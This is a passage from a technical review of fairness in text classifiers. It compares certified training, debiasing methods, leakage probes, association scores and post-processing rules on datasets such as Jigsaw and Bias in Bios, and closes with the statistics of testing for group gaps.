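The strongest evidence for invariance comes from Pruksachatkun and colleagues, who applied certified substitution training to two tasks. For toxicity, they used the Jigsaw dataset, which contains about 1.8 million comments from the platform Civil Comments. The comments are rated for toxicity and, in part of the data, for which groups they mention. They tested their models on a further 97,320 comments.

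The equalized-odds gap in this experiment is a sum over several genders and sexual orientations. For each group, it adds the difference between the group's false-positive rate and the overall false-positive rate to the same difference for true positives. Because it is a sum, it is not comparable with the averages in the previous experiment.

| Model and training | AUROC | Equalized-odds gap | False positives | True positives |
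|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN, ordinary | 0.957 | 0.508 | 0.197 | 0.311 |
| CNN, certified for synonyms | 0.913 | 0.184 | 0.005 | 0.179 |
| CNN, certified for synonyms and gender swaps | 0.947 | 0.237 | 0.062 | 0.175 |
| BERT, ordinary | 0.914 | 0.553 | 0.290 | 0.263 |
| BERT, certified for synonyms | 0.918 | 0.286 | 0.144 | 0.142 |
| BERT, certified for synonyms and gender swaps | 0.968 | 0.347 | 0.176 | 0.171 |

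Certified training reduced the gap by almost two thirds in the CNN and by almost half in BERT. But the synonym sets did not include gender swaps, so invariance to gender swaps cannot explain the improvement. When the researchers added those swaps, the gap grew again in both models.

Pruksachatkun and colleagues suggest that this is because their list contained only male and female terms, while the gap also covers sexual orientations and non-binary genders. Swapping the listed terms may have helped only comments about men and women. That would explain why the swaps did little good, but it is less clear why they would do harm.

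Another possible explanation is that certified training made the CNN flag fewer comments. Its false-positive gap, summed over all groups, was 0.005, so no group's false positive rate differed from the overall rate by more than half a percentage point. The easiest way to achieve this is to flag almost nothing. The paper warns that a classifier with a true positive rate of zero for every group would score perfectly on the true-positive measure. AUROC can't reveal this problem because it doesn't depend on the cut-off. When the researchers added gender swaps, the CNN's AUROC recovered and its false-positive gap grew, which would also fit this explanation.

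They also used LIME to estimate how much each word influenced a model's predictions. Gendered words appeared 37 times among the most influential words for the ordinary CNN and 23 times for the certified one. For BERT, the count fell from 69 to 37. They ran this test only on harmless comments that the ordinary model had wrongly flagged and the certified model had not, so the drop may be smaller for comments in general.

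For occupations, the researchers used *Bias in Bios* and measured only the gap in true positive rates between women and men:

| Training | CNN accuracy | CNN gap | BERT accuracy | BERT gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.787 | 0.131 | 0.796 | 0.148 |
| Certified for synonyms | 0.743 | 0.127 | 0.744 | 0.134 |
| Certified for synonyms and gender swaps | 0.749 | 0.104 | 0.761 | 0.097 |

Here the gender swaps did help. Together with the synonyms, they reduced the gap by a fifth in the CNN and a third in BERT, but lowered accuracy by about four percentage points. Most of the gap remained, as one would expect if much of it comes from proxies.

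Certification did not clearly improve fairness enough to justify its lower accuracy. The paper states that certified training improved fairness more than other debiasing methods on both datasets. On the biographies, however, the CNN certified only for synonyms had a larger gap than all three alternatives, whose gaps ranged from 0.106 to 0.118. The alternative with the smallest gap removed a gender direction from the CNN's input word vectors. It nearly matched the gap of the model certified for gender swaps (0.106 against 0.104) and was more accurate (0.767 against 0.749).

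### Swap gaps and group gaps side by side

Tokpo, Delobelle and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can It Go?*, measured swap gaps and group gaps in the same classifiers. They fine-tuned BERT-large on biographies from the seven most female and the seven most male occupations, and on Jigsaw comments about women or men. They swapped names as well as gendered words.

Besides Sent-Debias, the experiments included three other ways to make the model less sensitive to gender. Context-debias retrains BERT so that its vectors for words like "nurse" are perpendicular to those for words like "she". The other two methods add copies of texts with the gendered words swapped. One adds them to the general text on which BERT first learns language, and the other adds them to the training data for the task.

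| Method | Biographies: swap gap | Biographies: gap in true positive rates | Jigsaw: swap gap | Jigsaw: gap in true positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.051 | 0.135 | 0.116 | 0.044 |
| Context-debias | 0.051 | 0.140 | 0.116 | 0.047 |
| Swapped copies in general text | 0.047 | 0.132 | 0.115 | 0.055 |
| Sent-Debias | 0.007 | 0.132 | 0.069 | 0.074 |
| Swapped copies in task data | 0.008 | 0.122 | 0.010 | 0.027 |
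| Swapped copies in both | 0.007 | 0.116 | 0.008 | 0.026 |

On the biographies, Sent-Debias removed 86% of the swap gap and 2% of the group gap. Adding swapped copies to the task data removed slightly less of the swap gap and about 10% of the group gap. Both changes in the group gap are small compared with its standard deviation across the ten test runs, which was 0.02 to 0.03.

On Jigsaw, Sent-Debias reduced the swap gap by 40%, but the gap in true positive rates rose from 0.044 to 0.074. The gap in true positive rates also rose with ALBERT-large, a related model, from 0.077 to 0.102, though the results for that model varied a lot between runs.

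Adding swapped copies to the task data worked much better on Jigsaw. It reduced the gap in true positive rates by almost 40% and the gap in false positive rates from 0.118 to 0.065. Adding swapped copies to the general text as well reduced the false positive gap to 0.038. The results may differ between the two datasets because the listed words often determine the gender of the people a comment mentions, whereas a biography also contains other clues to its subject's gender.

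Tokpo and colleagues found that swap gaps and group gaps generally fell together, mostly because changes to the task data reduced both. A lower swap gap can therefore be a good sign when it comes from better training data, but the results for Sent-Debias show that the swap gap can also fall when the group gap does not.

To test how much gender information remained in the vectors of stereotyped words, they also trained a probe on the vectors of openly gendered words and applied it to words such as "nurse" and "engineer" in sentences without gendered words. The probe assigned 78% of these words to the stereotypical gender in ordinary BERT-large and 76% after Sent-Debias. Its average confidence, measured as the distance of the predicted probability from one half, fell from 0.20 to 0.02. Sent-Debias weakened the gender signal without changing its direction, and a classifier trained on the vectors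 can amplify a weak signal.

### Leakage from the representation

In *Does Representational Fairness Imply Empirical Fairness?*, Shen, Han and colleagues (2022) compared eight training methods on two tasks to test whether classifiers with less leakage also have smaller group gaps.

In the first task, Moji, a classifier predicts whether a tweet is happy or sad. The sensitive attribute is whether the author writes in African American or standard American English, which serves as a proxy for ethnicity. In the 100,000 training tweets, 80% of those in African American English are happy and 80% of those in standard English are sad. The 8,000 test tweets are split equally among the four combinations of dialect and sentiment. The second task is to predict a person's occupation, using all 28 occupations in *Bias in Bios*.

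For both tasks, the researchers kept the encoder fixed and trained further layers on top of it. They measured leakage by applying a neural network to the last layer before the prediction. The group gap is the root mean square of the differences in true positive rates across all labels. All numbers are percentages or percentage points.

| Method | Moji: accuracy | Moji: leakage | Moji: group gap | Biographies: accuracy | Biographies: leakage | Biographies: group gap |
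|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.3 | 87.9 | 38.8 | 82.3 | 98.0 | 14.9 |
| INLP | 73.3 | 86.7 | 14.4 | 82.3 | 97.6 | 11.4 |
| Adversarial training | 75.6 | 78.8 | 9.6 | 81.9 | 88.6 | 9.4 |
| FairBatch | 75.1 | 88.4 | 9.4 | 82.2 | 98.0 | 10.5 |
| EO-GLB | 75.2 | 85.7 | 9.9 | 81.7 | 97.2 | 11.6 |
| Gate | 76.2 | 100.0 | 9.9 | 83.7 | 100.0 | 9.6 |
| Contrastive, across all texts | 75.8 | 54.2 | 11.9 | 82.1 | 76.3 | 15.7 |
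| Contrastive, within each label | 74.1 | 80.1 | 15.9 | 81.8 | 84.9 | 14.8 |

FairBatch and EO-GLB change how often training examples are used, or how much weight they get, to equalize error rates directly. They reduced the group gap on Moji by about three quarters but left the leakage almost unchanged. The study's two new contrastive methods pull texts with the same label together and mix the groups, either overall or within each label. Mixing the groups overall gave by far the lowest leakage on both tasks, but on the biographies it produced a slightly larger group gap than ordinary training.

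The contrastive methods may work poorly with many labels. In tests on subsets of the occupations, their trade-off between accuracy and equal treatment was among the best with two occupations and the worst with eight.

The most striking case is Gate, which adds information about the group to the representation, so a probe can recover the attribute every time. Its training also balances the groups to keep the classifier from learning misleading associations. Gate had the highest accuracy on both tasks and nearly the smallest group gap.

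Giving a classifier the author's group as an input can make its predictions fairer. In the Moji training data, signs of African American English predict a happy label, so an ordinary classifier learns to treat the dialect as a sign of happiness. A classifier that receives the dialect as a separate input and is trained on balanced data can learn what the same words mean in each dialect. But it needs each author's group whenever it makes a prediction.

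Shen and colleagues found that, across the methods, the correlation between low leakage and small group gaps was 0.072 on Moji and −0.222 on the biographies. They conclude that fair representations do not imply fair predictions. The correlations are less precise than they seem. They fitted a normal distribution to the five training runs of each method and drew 20,000 samples from each family of methods, but these samples cannot add information about methods other than the eight they tested. Leaving out Gate, a method designed to have full leakage, could change the result considerably.

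The finding is also consistent with the proof that an independent representation guarantees equal predictions, because none of the representations was independent. Even the 54.2% on Moji was probably an underestimate. That classifier had a group gap of 11.9 points. If the gap has the same size and direction for happy and sad tweets, as seems likely given the skewed training data, an observer who saw only the predicted mood could guess the dialect about 56% of the time, and the best possible probe must do at least as well. Shen and colleagues describe their leakage figures as lower bounds.

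On Moji, INLP removed more than half of the group gap, although a neural network could still recover the dialect 86.7% of the time. This fits the guarantee for linear yes-or-no classifiers described earlier. On the task with 28 occupations, where that guarantee does not apply, INLP removed less than a quarter of the gap.

### Debiasing before fine-tuning

Many developers take an encoder someone else has trained and fine-tune it for their own task. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) tested whether debiasing the encoder before fine-tuning still helps afterwards. They used RoBERTa and the biographies without pronouns, and calculated the ratio between women's and men's true positive rates in each occupation. They quantified bias in the original encoder with an association score, which measures how strongly RoBERTa links "he" and "she" to each occupation.

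Applying Sent-Debias before fine-tuning lowered the association score as intended, but it hardly changed the ratios of male to female recognition rates. The classifier still recognised male surgeons at 1.3 times the rate of female surgeons. Even when the researchers multiplied the correction by 50, the ratios across occupations had a correlation of 0.96 with those of the unmodified model.

The same pattern appeared when Steed and colleagues trained a model from random weights, with no previous training. Its ratios had a correlation of 0.93 with those of the ordinary model. This model had no earlier bias to inherit, so it must have learned the pattern from the biographies. In a regression, a share of women ten percentage points higher in an occupation was associated with a ratio about 6.5% higher. A change in the association score as large as the one Sent-Debias produced for nurses corresponded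 to a change of only 0.5% in the ratio.

Balancing the number of women and men in each occupation did not help either, as the correlation with the original ratios was 0.94. Balancing does not change how biographies describe women and men, so the proxies remain.

Previous training mattered more in a second task, recognising toxic Wikipedia comments. The researchers removed all comments with certain identity terms from the fine-tuning data and measured how often the classifier wrongly flagged comments with each term. The pattern barely changed for RoBERTa (its correlation with the original pattern was 0.93), but the correlation fell to 0.09 for a model that started from random weights. RoBERTa had presumably learned from the web how people use words like "gay", and it classified a text consisting only of that word as toxic. Removing a term from the fine-tuning data is therefore weaker than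 blindness, which also hides the term from the finished classifier.

The effects of debiasing can last through fine-tuning in other circumstances. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) first fine-tuned a language model with a debiasing objective on one or more tasks, then replaced the classification layer and fine-tuned the model again without debiasing. The paper reports that this can reduce bias in the final classifier, in tests on hate speech, toxicity, occupations and pronouns. Steed and colleagues consider their own results broadly compatible with this, since both studies suggest that fine-tuning can overwrite what a model learned before. The early debiasing in the 2020 paper was itself fine-tuning, on tasks similar to the final ones.

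### Association scores and unequal errors

Association scores are popular because they require no trained classifier and no data about real groups. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) tested whether such scores predict unequal errors, using WEAT, the word-vector test from which SEAT derives. They trained word2vec and fastText word vectors and made them either less or more biased. They then used each version in systems that resolve pronouns in English or detect hate speech in English and Spanish.

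Across hundreds of trained models, no relationship between WEAT and the gaps in precision or recall held in all conditions. The link was clearest where the test and the task used the same kind of words. When models used word2vec vectors to match pronouns with occupations, WEAT had a moderate positive correlation with these gaps, but the correlation disappeared with fastText. For hate speech in English, WEAT's correlation with the recall gap was positive when the researchers had edited the finished vectors and negative when they had changed the training text.

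Later work suggests that part of the problem was a mismatch between the tests. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with association scores based on words from the tasks themselves, and found moderate to high correlations for pronouns but still weak or absent ones for hate speech. Even a highly correlated score could not replace testing the system, because at a WEAT score of zero the pronoun system's F1 score still differed by about 0.1 between stereotypical and other sentences.

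The choice of data matters for sentence encoders too. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) re-examined a measure of gender information in representations. The measure had correlated strongly with unequal predictions when both came from the same dataset, but the correlation almost disappeared (r² = 0.025) when the measure was computed on a different dataset. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) fine-tuned five language models on *Bias in Bios* and found that some association scores correlated strongly with the gender gap and others much less. With only five models, strong correlations can easily arise by chance.

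Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard (2023) argue in *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models* that there is no reason to expect a link between association scores and unequal performance, because the scores concern the people whom words refer to, while unequal performance may concern the people who use the words. They imagine four groups, from the north, east, south and west, each of which expresses negative feelings partly by mentioning one of the others. Southerners, for example, use "northern" as a negative word.

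Suppose southerners use "northern" as a negative word and northerners never use it. A sentiment classifier trained on texts from both groups learns that the word is negative. Debiasing the model to treat it as neutral doesn't help northerners and makes the classifier worse for southerners. Debiasing a word helps the group it names only if members of that group use the word more often than others, or differently. Cabello and colleagues cite several studies in which words for one group were used more by another. On Chinese social media, for instance, the names of male pop stars were among the best signs that a user was a young woman.

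They also compared 13 language models, including versions of BERT and RoBERTa. To measure unequal performance, they tested how well each model predicted the words that women and men had chosen to fill gaps in sentences. The differences between women and men were small, at most 1.63 percentage points, and did not rise or fall with the association scores. The correlation between the size of one association score and the difference in precision, calculated from the published numbers, is about −0.04. With 13 models, the true correlation could still be anywhere between roughly −0.6 and 0.5.

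The thought experiment applies when the attribute belongs to the author. It is less convincing for biographies and toxic comments, where the classifier's errors harm the people named or described.

### Large language models

Evidence from recent language models is mixed, partly because the studies measure different things. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) dispute the conclusion that a model's original biases don't matter for its later use. Earlier studies mostly fine-tuned their models, but many people now adapt a model by putting instructions or examples in a prompt, which leaves its weights unchanged.

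One experiment tested versions of Llama 3, Falcon and Mistral on WinoBias, a set of sentences in which a pronoun could refer to one of two occupations. For each occupation, the experiment measured how much more often a model chose it when the pronoun was male than when it was female, once from the probabilities the model assigned to possible continuations and once from its answers to a multiple-choice prompt. The two measurements had a correlation of at least 0.94 in every model. In a separate test with questions about other groups, the correlation ranged from at least 0.42 for nationality to at least 0.99 for socioeconomic status.

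The high correlations are less surprising given that both measurements used the same sentences and formula. They are also weak evidence of the bias's size. In the largest Llama model, the average difference between male and female pronouns fell from 22.0 to 9.9 percentage points with a simple prompt, although the pattern across occupations barely changed.

An experiment on decisions had a different result. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested eight current models with Chilean surnames, some of which suggest an elite background. When forced to guess, most models linked elite surnames to prestigious universities and schools. The difference from common surnames ranged from 6 to 62 points out of 100 and was largest for Gemini 3.6 Flash.

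The models then scored 192 invented profiles of people seeking a university place, a job, a research fellowship or legal aid. Each profile appeared with different surnames but was otherwise identical. For five models, including Gemini 3.6 Flash, the effect of an elite surname was reliably smaller than a tenth of a standard deviation. The results for the other three were less certain, but none showed a large advantage for elite surnames. Across the eight models, the correlation between association and effect was 0.20, an estimate too imprecise to rule out a real relationship.

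One model, Qwen 3.7 Max, gave lower scores to profiles with a surname than to the same profiles without one, by 2.7 points for elite surnames, 3.3 for common ones and 5.8 for rare ones. A test that compared only elite with common surnames would have missed this penalty.

Both studies changed only a pronoun or a name, so they measured sensitivity to particular words. Real applicants from different backgrounds also differ in details such as languages and hobbies, and these details changed the models' choices in Tan and colleagues' résumé experiment.

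## Training and testing for independence of predictions

Developers can also train directly for independence if they know which group each text belongs to. Some methods need this information during training, some at prediction time, and some only for a separate set of texts. Developers still need to test the finished classifier, because training only approximates independence.

### Conditional contrastive learning

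Chi and colleagues train an encoder with the aim of making Z, its representation of a text, independent of the text's group A given its label Y (Z ⟂ A | Y). Every classifier built on such an encoder would satisfy equalized odds. They first make an altered copy of each text, for example by translating it into another language and back or by replacing some words with synonyms. FairFil's copies swap the gendered words, but Chi and colleagues' copies keep the label and group of the original. Z′ is the representation of the copy.

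The method assumes that the copy and the label together almost determine the original's representation:

H(Z | Z′, Y) ≤ ε

where H is the remaining uncertainty and ε is small. Lemma 3.1 of the paper then says that

I(Z; A | Y) = I(Z′; Z | Y) − I(Z′; Z | A, Y), to within ε.

The first term on the right is everything that the original and its copy have in common within a label, including their group. The second is what they have in common beyond the group, so the difference is the information about the group. To prove the lemma, Chi and colleagues expand both terms into entropies, which gives

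I(Z′; Z | Y) − I(Z′; Z | A, Y) = I(Z; A | Y) + H(Z | Z′, A, Y) − H(Z | Z′, Y).

Both entropies on the right lie between 0 and ε, because knowing the group as well cannot increase the uncertainty. They therefore differ by at most ε. (This holds for vectors with finitely many possible values. The entropy of a continuous vector can be negative.)

To make I(Z; A | Y) small, training has to reduce the first term and increase the second. It uses one loss for each. The supervised contrastive loss is

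L_sup = −Σᵢ [1 / (N(yᵢ) − 1)] Σⱼ log [ exp(zᵢ·zⱼ/τ) / Σₖ exp(zᵢ·zₖ/τ) ]

where j runs over the other texts in the batch with the same label, k over all other texts, N(yᵢ) is the number of texts with label yᵢ, and τ is a scaling constant. The other loss is

L_CS = −Σᵢ [1 / (N(aᵢ, yᵢ) − 1)] log [ exp(zᵢ·z′ᵢ/τ) / Σₖ exp(zᵢ·zₖ/τ) ]

where k runs only over texts with the same label and the same group. L_sup pulls all surgeons' biographies together. L_CS keeps each biography near its own copy but pushes female surgeons away from other female surgeons, and male surgeons from other male surgeons. Minimising L_sup + λ L_CS should therefore mix the two groups within each occupation.

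The lemma does not guarantee that it will. L_sup corresponds to a bound on the first term only under the further assumption that the similarity of two vectors is proportional to the probability that one is a copy of the other. The losses can also conflict. If everyone in the same occupation had the same vector, Z ⟂ A | Y would hold exactly and L_sup would favour the result. But L_CS would be positive, not zero as the paper says, because a text's own copy would be only one of many equally good matches. L_CS would therefore push the vectors apart again.

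Chi and colleagues tested the contrastive method with BERT on 42,906 Jigsaw comments with race or ethnicity labels and on 393,423 biographies without names and pronouns. In the better of two versions, they trained the encoder first, froze it, and then trained the classifier. Raising λ reduced the equalized-odds gap on both datasets but lowered the F1 score. The contrastive method and INLP, adapted to equalized odds, had the best trade-offs between the gap and F1, ahead of adversarial training. The two performed about equally on the biographies. On Jigsaw, the contrastive method had the smaller gap at F1 scores around 0.58, and INLP did better at scores between 0.62 and 0.64.

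The new objective therefore did not clearly beat repeated linear projection (INLP), although its results varied less. INLP's results depended heavily on how the encoder had been trained. In the comparison by Shen and colleagues, a similar contrastive method hardly changed the gap on the biographies.

### Penalties on the predictions

Veitch and colleagues apply a penalty to the classifier's scores instead of the representation. They measure how much the scores differ between groups by the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which takes a large family of smooth functions and finds the one whose average differs most between two distributions. With a suitable family, it is zero only if the distributions are identical, whereas LEACE only makes the averages of the vectors equal. For a score h(X) and two groups, the penalties are

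marginal: MMD[ P(h(X) | A = 0), P(h(X) | A = 1) ]

conditional: the same distance among cases with Y = 0, plus the same distance among cases with Y = 1.

A marginal penalty of zero gives demographic parity, and a conditional penalty of zero gives equalized odds. Veitch and colleagues want counterfactual invariance, so they choose the penalty that matches the condition their theorem derives from the causal structure. They use the marginal penalty if the text causes the label and the association between label and attribute comes from confounding. They use the conditional penalty if the label causes the text or the association comes from selection. Someone who wants demographic parity or equalized odds for its own sake can choose the penalty without a causal graph.

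Using the wrong penalty can do harm. In the Amazon reviews with altered spellings of "the", the label causes the text. Exchanging the spellings changed as few as 1.4% of BERT's predictions with the conditional penalty, compared with at best 2.8% with the marginal penalty, and strong marginal penalties reduced accuracy. In another test, the classifier predicted whether a product was clothing, and the attribute was whether the review was positive or negative. The marginal penalty made these predictions more sensitive to swapped adjectives than they were with no penalty.

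A penalty can also be too strong. In one task, the model judged whether two sentences contradict each other, and the attribute was whether a negation such as "not" was present. A moderate conditional penalty greatly improved accuracy in the group with the lowest accuracy, but an excessive one made the model give every pair the same answer. None of these experiments used gender, race or another sensitive attribute, so they support the general method more than its use for fairness.

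Xu (2026), in *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier*, penalises I(Ŷ; A | Y) directly, estimating it from the average predicted probabilities for each label and group in a batch. Unlike a weak adversary's estimate, this one tends to be too high, by about

K_Y (K_Ŷ − 1)(K_A − 1) / 2n

where the Ks are the numbers of possible labels, predictions and groups, n is the number of texts, and the unit is the nat (1.44 bits). With two of each and a batch of 128, the excess is 0.008, which is negligible. With 28 occupations it would be 2.95, although a person's gender contains at most 0.69 nats. The formula is accurate only for large samples, but the result shows that a batch of 128 is far too small for the full occupation task.

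Xu's experiments used tables and photographs, not text. On photographs of faces, several competing methods seemed fair after a cut-off turned their scores into yes-or-no decisions, but the scores still depended on the sensitive attribute. Changing the cut-off later could therefore bring back the gap between groups' decisions.

### Training without attribute labels

Many datasets don't record gender or race, and data-protection law can restrict collecting this information. In *Fair Text Classification via Transferable Representations*, Leteno, Perrot and colleagues (2025) therefore train a separate network to predict the attribute, using other texts if necessary.

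Their method uses the Wasserstein dependency measure,

I_W(Ŷ, A) = W₁[ p(Ŷ, A), p(Ŷ) p(A) ]

where W₁ is the smallest average distance over which one would have to move probability to turn the actual joint distribution into the one that would hold under independence. Leteno and colleagues prove that this measure is a weighted sum of violations of demographic parity:

I_W(Ŷ, A) = c Σₐ P(a) Σ_ŷ |P(ŷ | a) − P(ŷ)|

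The constant c depends on how one measures distance. With c = 1 and two groups of equal size, the sum is the total variation distance between the groups' predictions, which is 0.6 for the "patient education" classifier.

Training cannot use this quantity directly, because A is unknown and picking the most likely class is not a differentiable step. Leteno and colleagues replace A with the hidden vector Z_A of the attribute network, and Ŷ with the hidden vector Z_Y of the classifier. They then minimise

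task loss + β I_W(Z_Y, Z_A).

Two bounds connect this objective to demographic parity. If  is the attribute network's guess, then

I_W(Ŷ, A) ≤ I_W(Ŷ, Â) + 4c P(Â ≠ A).

On the biographies, the attribute network was right 99% of the time, so with c = 1 its errors add at most 0.04. On the Moji tweets, it was right 88.5% of the time, and its errors can add up to 0.46, almost half the highest possible value for two equal groups. Another bound relates the guesses and predictions to the hidden vectors, but it is tight only if both networks are confident. During training, another network estimates the distance, and like an adversary, it may miss some of the dependence.

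With a fixed BERT encoder, the method reduced the gap in true positive rates between groups on Moji from 38.8 to 8.6 percentage points and raised accuracy from 72.3% to 75.2%. On the biographies, the gap fell from 14.9 to 11.0 points with no loss of accuracy. The training objective, however, targets demographic parity rather than equal true positive rates. Differences in demographic parity also fell as β increased, but levelled off at about β = 5.

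A probe could still recover gender from the classifier's hidden vectors 96.5% of the time, compared with 98.0% before. Raising β to 100 lowered this to 77.7%, but the group gap was 12.1 points, slightly larger than at β = 1.

Leteno and colleagues also trained the attribute network on other texts and then used it for the biographies:

| Training data for the attribute network | Its accuracy on the biographies | Group gap |
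|---|---|---|
| Not used (ordinary classifier) | – | 14.9 |
| 1% of the biographies | 99.0% | 11.0 |
| 8,640 synthetic sentences | 98.1% | 11.1 |
| 2,700 generated descriptions of people | 98.4% | 11.1 |
| The descriptions without gendered words | 75.3% | 13.2 |
| The same, adapted to the biographies | 98.0% | 11.3 |

In the last row, training also made the network's vectors for the descriptions resemble its vectors for the biographies. The method worked almost as well without gender labels for the biographies as with them. But gender was easy to recognise in the biographies, which Leteno and colleagues attribute to gender markers in the text. An author's gender would be much harder to predict from a text without such markers, and the first bound would then guarantee little. Leteno and colleagues could not repeat the test on Moji because they lacked a second dataset with dialect labels.

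### A different decision rule for each group

Developers can also leave the encoder and the classifier as they are and adjust the decisions. In the "patient education" example, the classifier predicts "nurse" for 800 of the 1,000 women and 200 of the 1,000 men. The following rule gives both groups a rate of 50%:

- For women, predict "nurse" for a random 62.5% of those whose biographies mention patient education, and for nobody else.
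- For men, predict "nurse" for everyone whose biography mentions it, and for a random 37.5% of the others.

Each group now has 500 positive predictions, so demographic parity holds, but accuracy falls from 70% to 58%. The rule changes the predictions for 300 women from positive to negative, although 210 of them are nurses, and for 300 men from negative to positive, although 210 of them are not. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) object to demographic parity because it permits this kind of exchange.

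In this example, any common rate between 20% and 80% would give the same overall accuracy, and the rate would again determine how the errors are divided between the groups.

The adjusted rule doesn't satisfy equalized odds, because its true positive rates are 56.5% for women and 60.5% for men, and its false positive rates are 39.5% and 43.5%. Hardt and colleagues show how to find the rule with the lowest error that does. Randomly accepting some rejected people, or rejecting some accepted ones, can give a group any pair of false and true positive rates within a four-sided region. Its corners are (0, 0), (1, 1), the classifier's current rates for the group, and the rates it would have if every prediction were reversed. Equalized odds requires both groups to have the same pair of rates, so the pair must lie in both regions. A linear program with four unknowns finds the one with the lowest error.

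In the example, the solution is to accept 65.2% of the women with the mention, all the men with it, and 34.8% of the men without it. Both groups then have a true positive rate of 58.8% and a false positive rate of 41.2%. Accuracy is 58.8%, and a parity gap of 4.2 percentage points remains because the groups have different base rates.

These rules use chance because the encoder outputs only two values, so two women with identical biographies can get different predictions. When a score has many possible values, a separate threshold for each group can make most of the adjustment without chance. Such adjustments are usually called *post-processing*, and *Equalised Odds is not Equal Individual Odds* (2023) looks for versions that also account for fairness between individuals.

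Group-specific thresholds are hard to beat on tabular data. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, trained 11,000 models on census and medical survey data, using 20 combinations of learning algorithms and fairness methods. They took the model with the most accurate underlying scores and set group-specific thresholds to reach different levels of equalized odds. At every level, the adjusted model matched or beat the others. This is expected in theory if the scores are close to optimal. Cruz and Hardt did not test text, where scores may be further from optimal.

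The main practical obstacle is that the rule needs each person's group at prediction time. Chi and colleagues assume that this information is unavailable then, so the rule can't be used in their setting. Errors in the recorded groups can also make acceptance rates unequal. If the records were wrong for a random 10% of people, the rule for demographic parity would accept 53.75% of the women and 46.25% of the men, a gap of 7.5 percentage points. *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information* (2019) studies the corresponding problem for equalized odds.

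*A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (2024) also covers adjustments that do not use the recorded attribute at prediction time. In the example, such an adjustment would have to use the pronouns, because without them it could equalize the rates only by ignoring the mention of patient education.

### Which test supports which claim

The table shows the results of the usual tests on four classifiers: the original, its two adjusted versions, and the classifier that combines the pronoun with whether the graduation year is even or odd. The adjusted versions take the person's gender from the pronoun.

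| | Original | Adjusted for demographic parity | Adjusted for equalized odds | Graduation year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions changed by a pronoun swap | 0% | 37.5% | 34.8% | 100% |
| Best probe's accuracy on the representation | 80% | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| Parity gap, in points | 60 | 0 | 4.2 | 0 |
| Gap in true positive rates | 53.5 | 4.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gap in false positive rates | 53.5 | 4.1 | 0 | 0 |
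| Accuracy | 70% | 58% | 58.8% | 50% |

Only the original classifier passes the swap test, yet it has by far the largest gaps between groups. A result of 0% supports only the claim that the prediction does not depend on the swapped words in the texts tested. The test can even miss deliberate unequal treatment. If the adjusted classifiers took each person's gender from an application form instead of the pronoun, they would also pass, but they would still apply different rules to women and men.

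The first three classifiers share an encoder, so the probe's accuracy is the same for all three and cannot show that the adjustments worked. Low accuracy limits the possible gap only if the probe is close to the best possible one, so it is sensible to try several kinds. Parikh and colleagues tried logistic regression, boosted decision trees and three neural networks, and reported the most successful. They also note that a probe's result depends on the evaluation data as well as the model.

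Only the comparisons of the groups' rates measure demographic parity and equalized odds directly, but each result applies only to one classifier, with one cut-off, on one population. The comparisons also cannot show why a gap exists, because, as Hardt and colleagues prove, different causal situations can produce identical statistics for prediction, attribute and label.

### Labels, sample sizes and repeated tests

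To test demographic parity, an evaluator needs the predictions and the sensitive attribute for a representative sample of texts. Testing equalized odds also requires reliable true labels. The attribute must be the one the claim is about, since labels for people mentioned in comments cannot be used to test how a classifier treats the people who wrote them. A method that trains without attribute labels, like that of Leteno and colleagues, still needs them for testing.

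The sample also has to be large enough. For rates p₁ and p₀ in groups of n₁ and n₀ people, an approximate 95% confidence interval for the gap is the measured difference plus or minus

1.96 × √[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₀(1 − p₀)/n₀ ]

With 1,000 women and 1,000 men and rates near 50%, the margin of error for the difference between them is 4.4 percentage points. Reducing it to one point would take about 19,200 people in each group. Estimates of true positive rates are less precise because they use only the actual nurses. For the classifier adjusted for demographic parity, the margin with 620 female and 380 male nurses is 6.3 points, so a test on these 2,000 biographies would usually fail to detect the classifier's real gap of 4.1 points.

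Failing to find a significant gap is not evidence of independence. An evaluator who wants to claim approximate parity should choose the largest acceptable gap in advance and check that the whole confidence interval for the gap lies within that limit.

Small groups and rare labels make gaps between groups much harder to estimate. *Can I Trust My Fairness Metric?* (2020) simulates a classifier with true positive rates of 95% and 90% in two groups. The smaller group makes up 20% of the data, and 20% of the cases in each group are positive. Estimating the five-point gap to within one point, with 95% probability, takes at least 96,000 labelled examples, because only 4% of them are positive cases from the smaller group.

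The 28 occupations in *Bias in Bios* pose the same problem. The dataset contains 1,406 rappers, so a test set with a quarter of the data has about 350. Even if half of them were women, the margin of error for the gap in true positive rates could be as large as ten points. And if an evaluator calculates a 95% confidence interval for each occupation, one or two of the 28 will probably exclude the true gap by chance.

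In very small groups, even the most extreme result may not be statistically significant. If half of all predictions are negative, the chance that four people all get a negative one is 1 in 16, which is above the usual 5% threshold. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calculates which combinations of group size and overall rate have this problem. In simulations for *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026), a real gap of 15 points met the statistical threshold for reporting in about 9% of runs with five group members and about 95% of runs with 120. The paper recommends publishing the raw gaps, confidence intervals and group sizes, and treating groups without a clear result as unresolved.

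Some methods can help when labelled data are scarce. *Is Your Classifier Actually Biased?* (2020) derives confidence intervals for text classifiers' demographic parity and equalized odds from small annotated samples. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) reports that bootstrap intervals, which are computed by repeatedly resampling the data, are unreliable for extremely small groups, and uses a Bayesian model for those cases.

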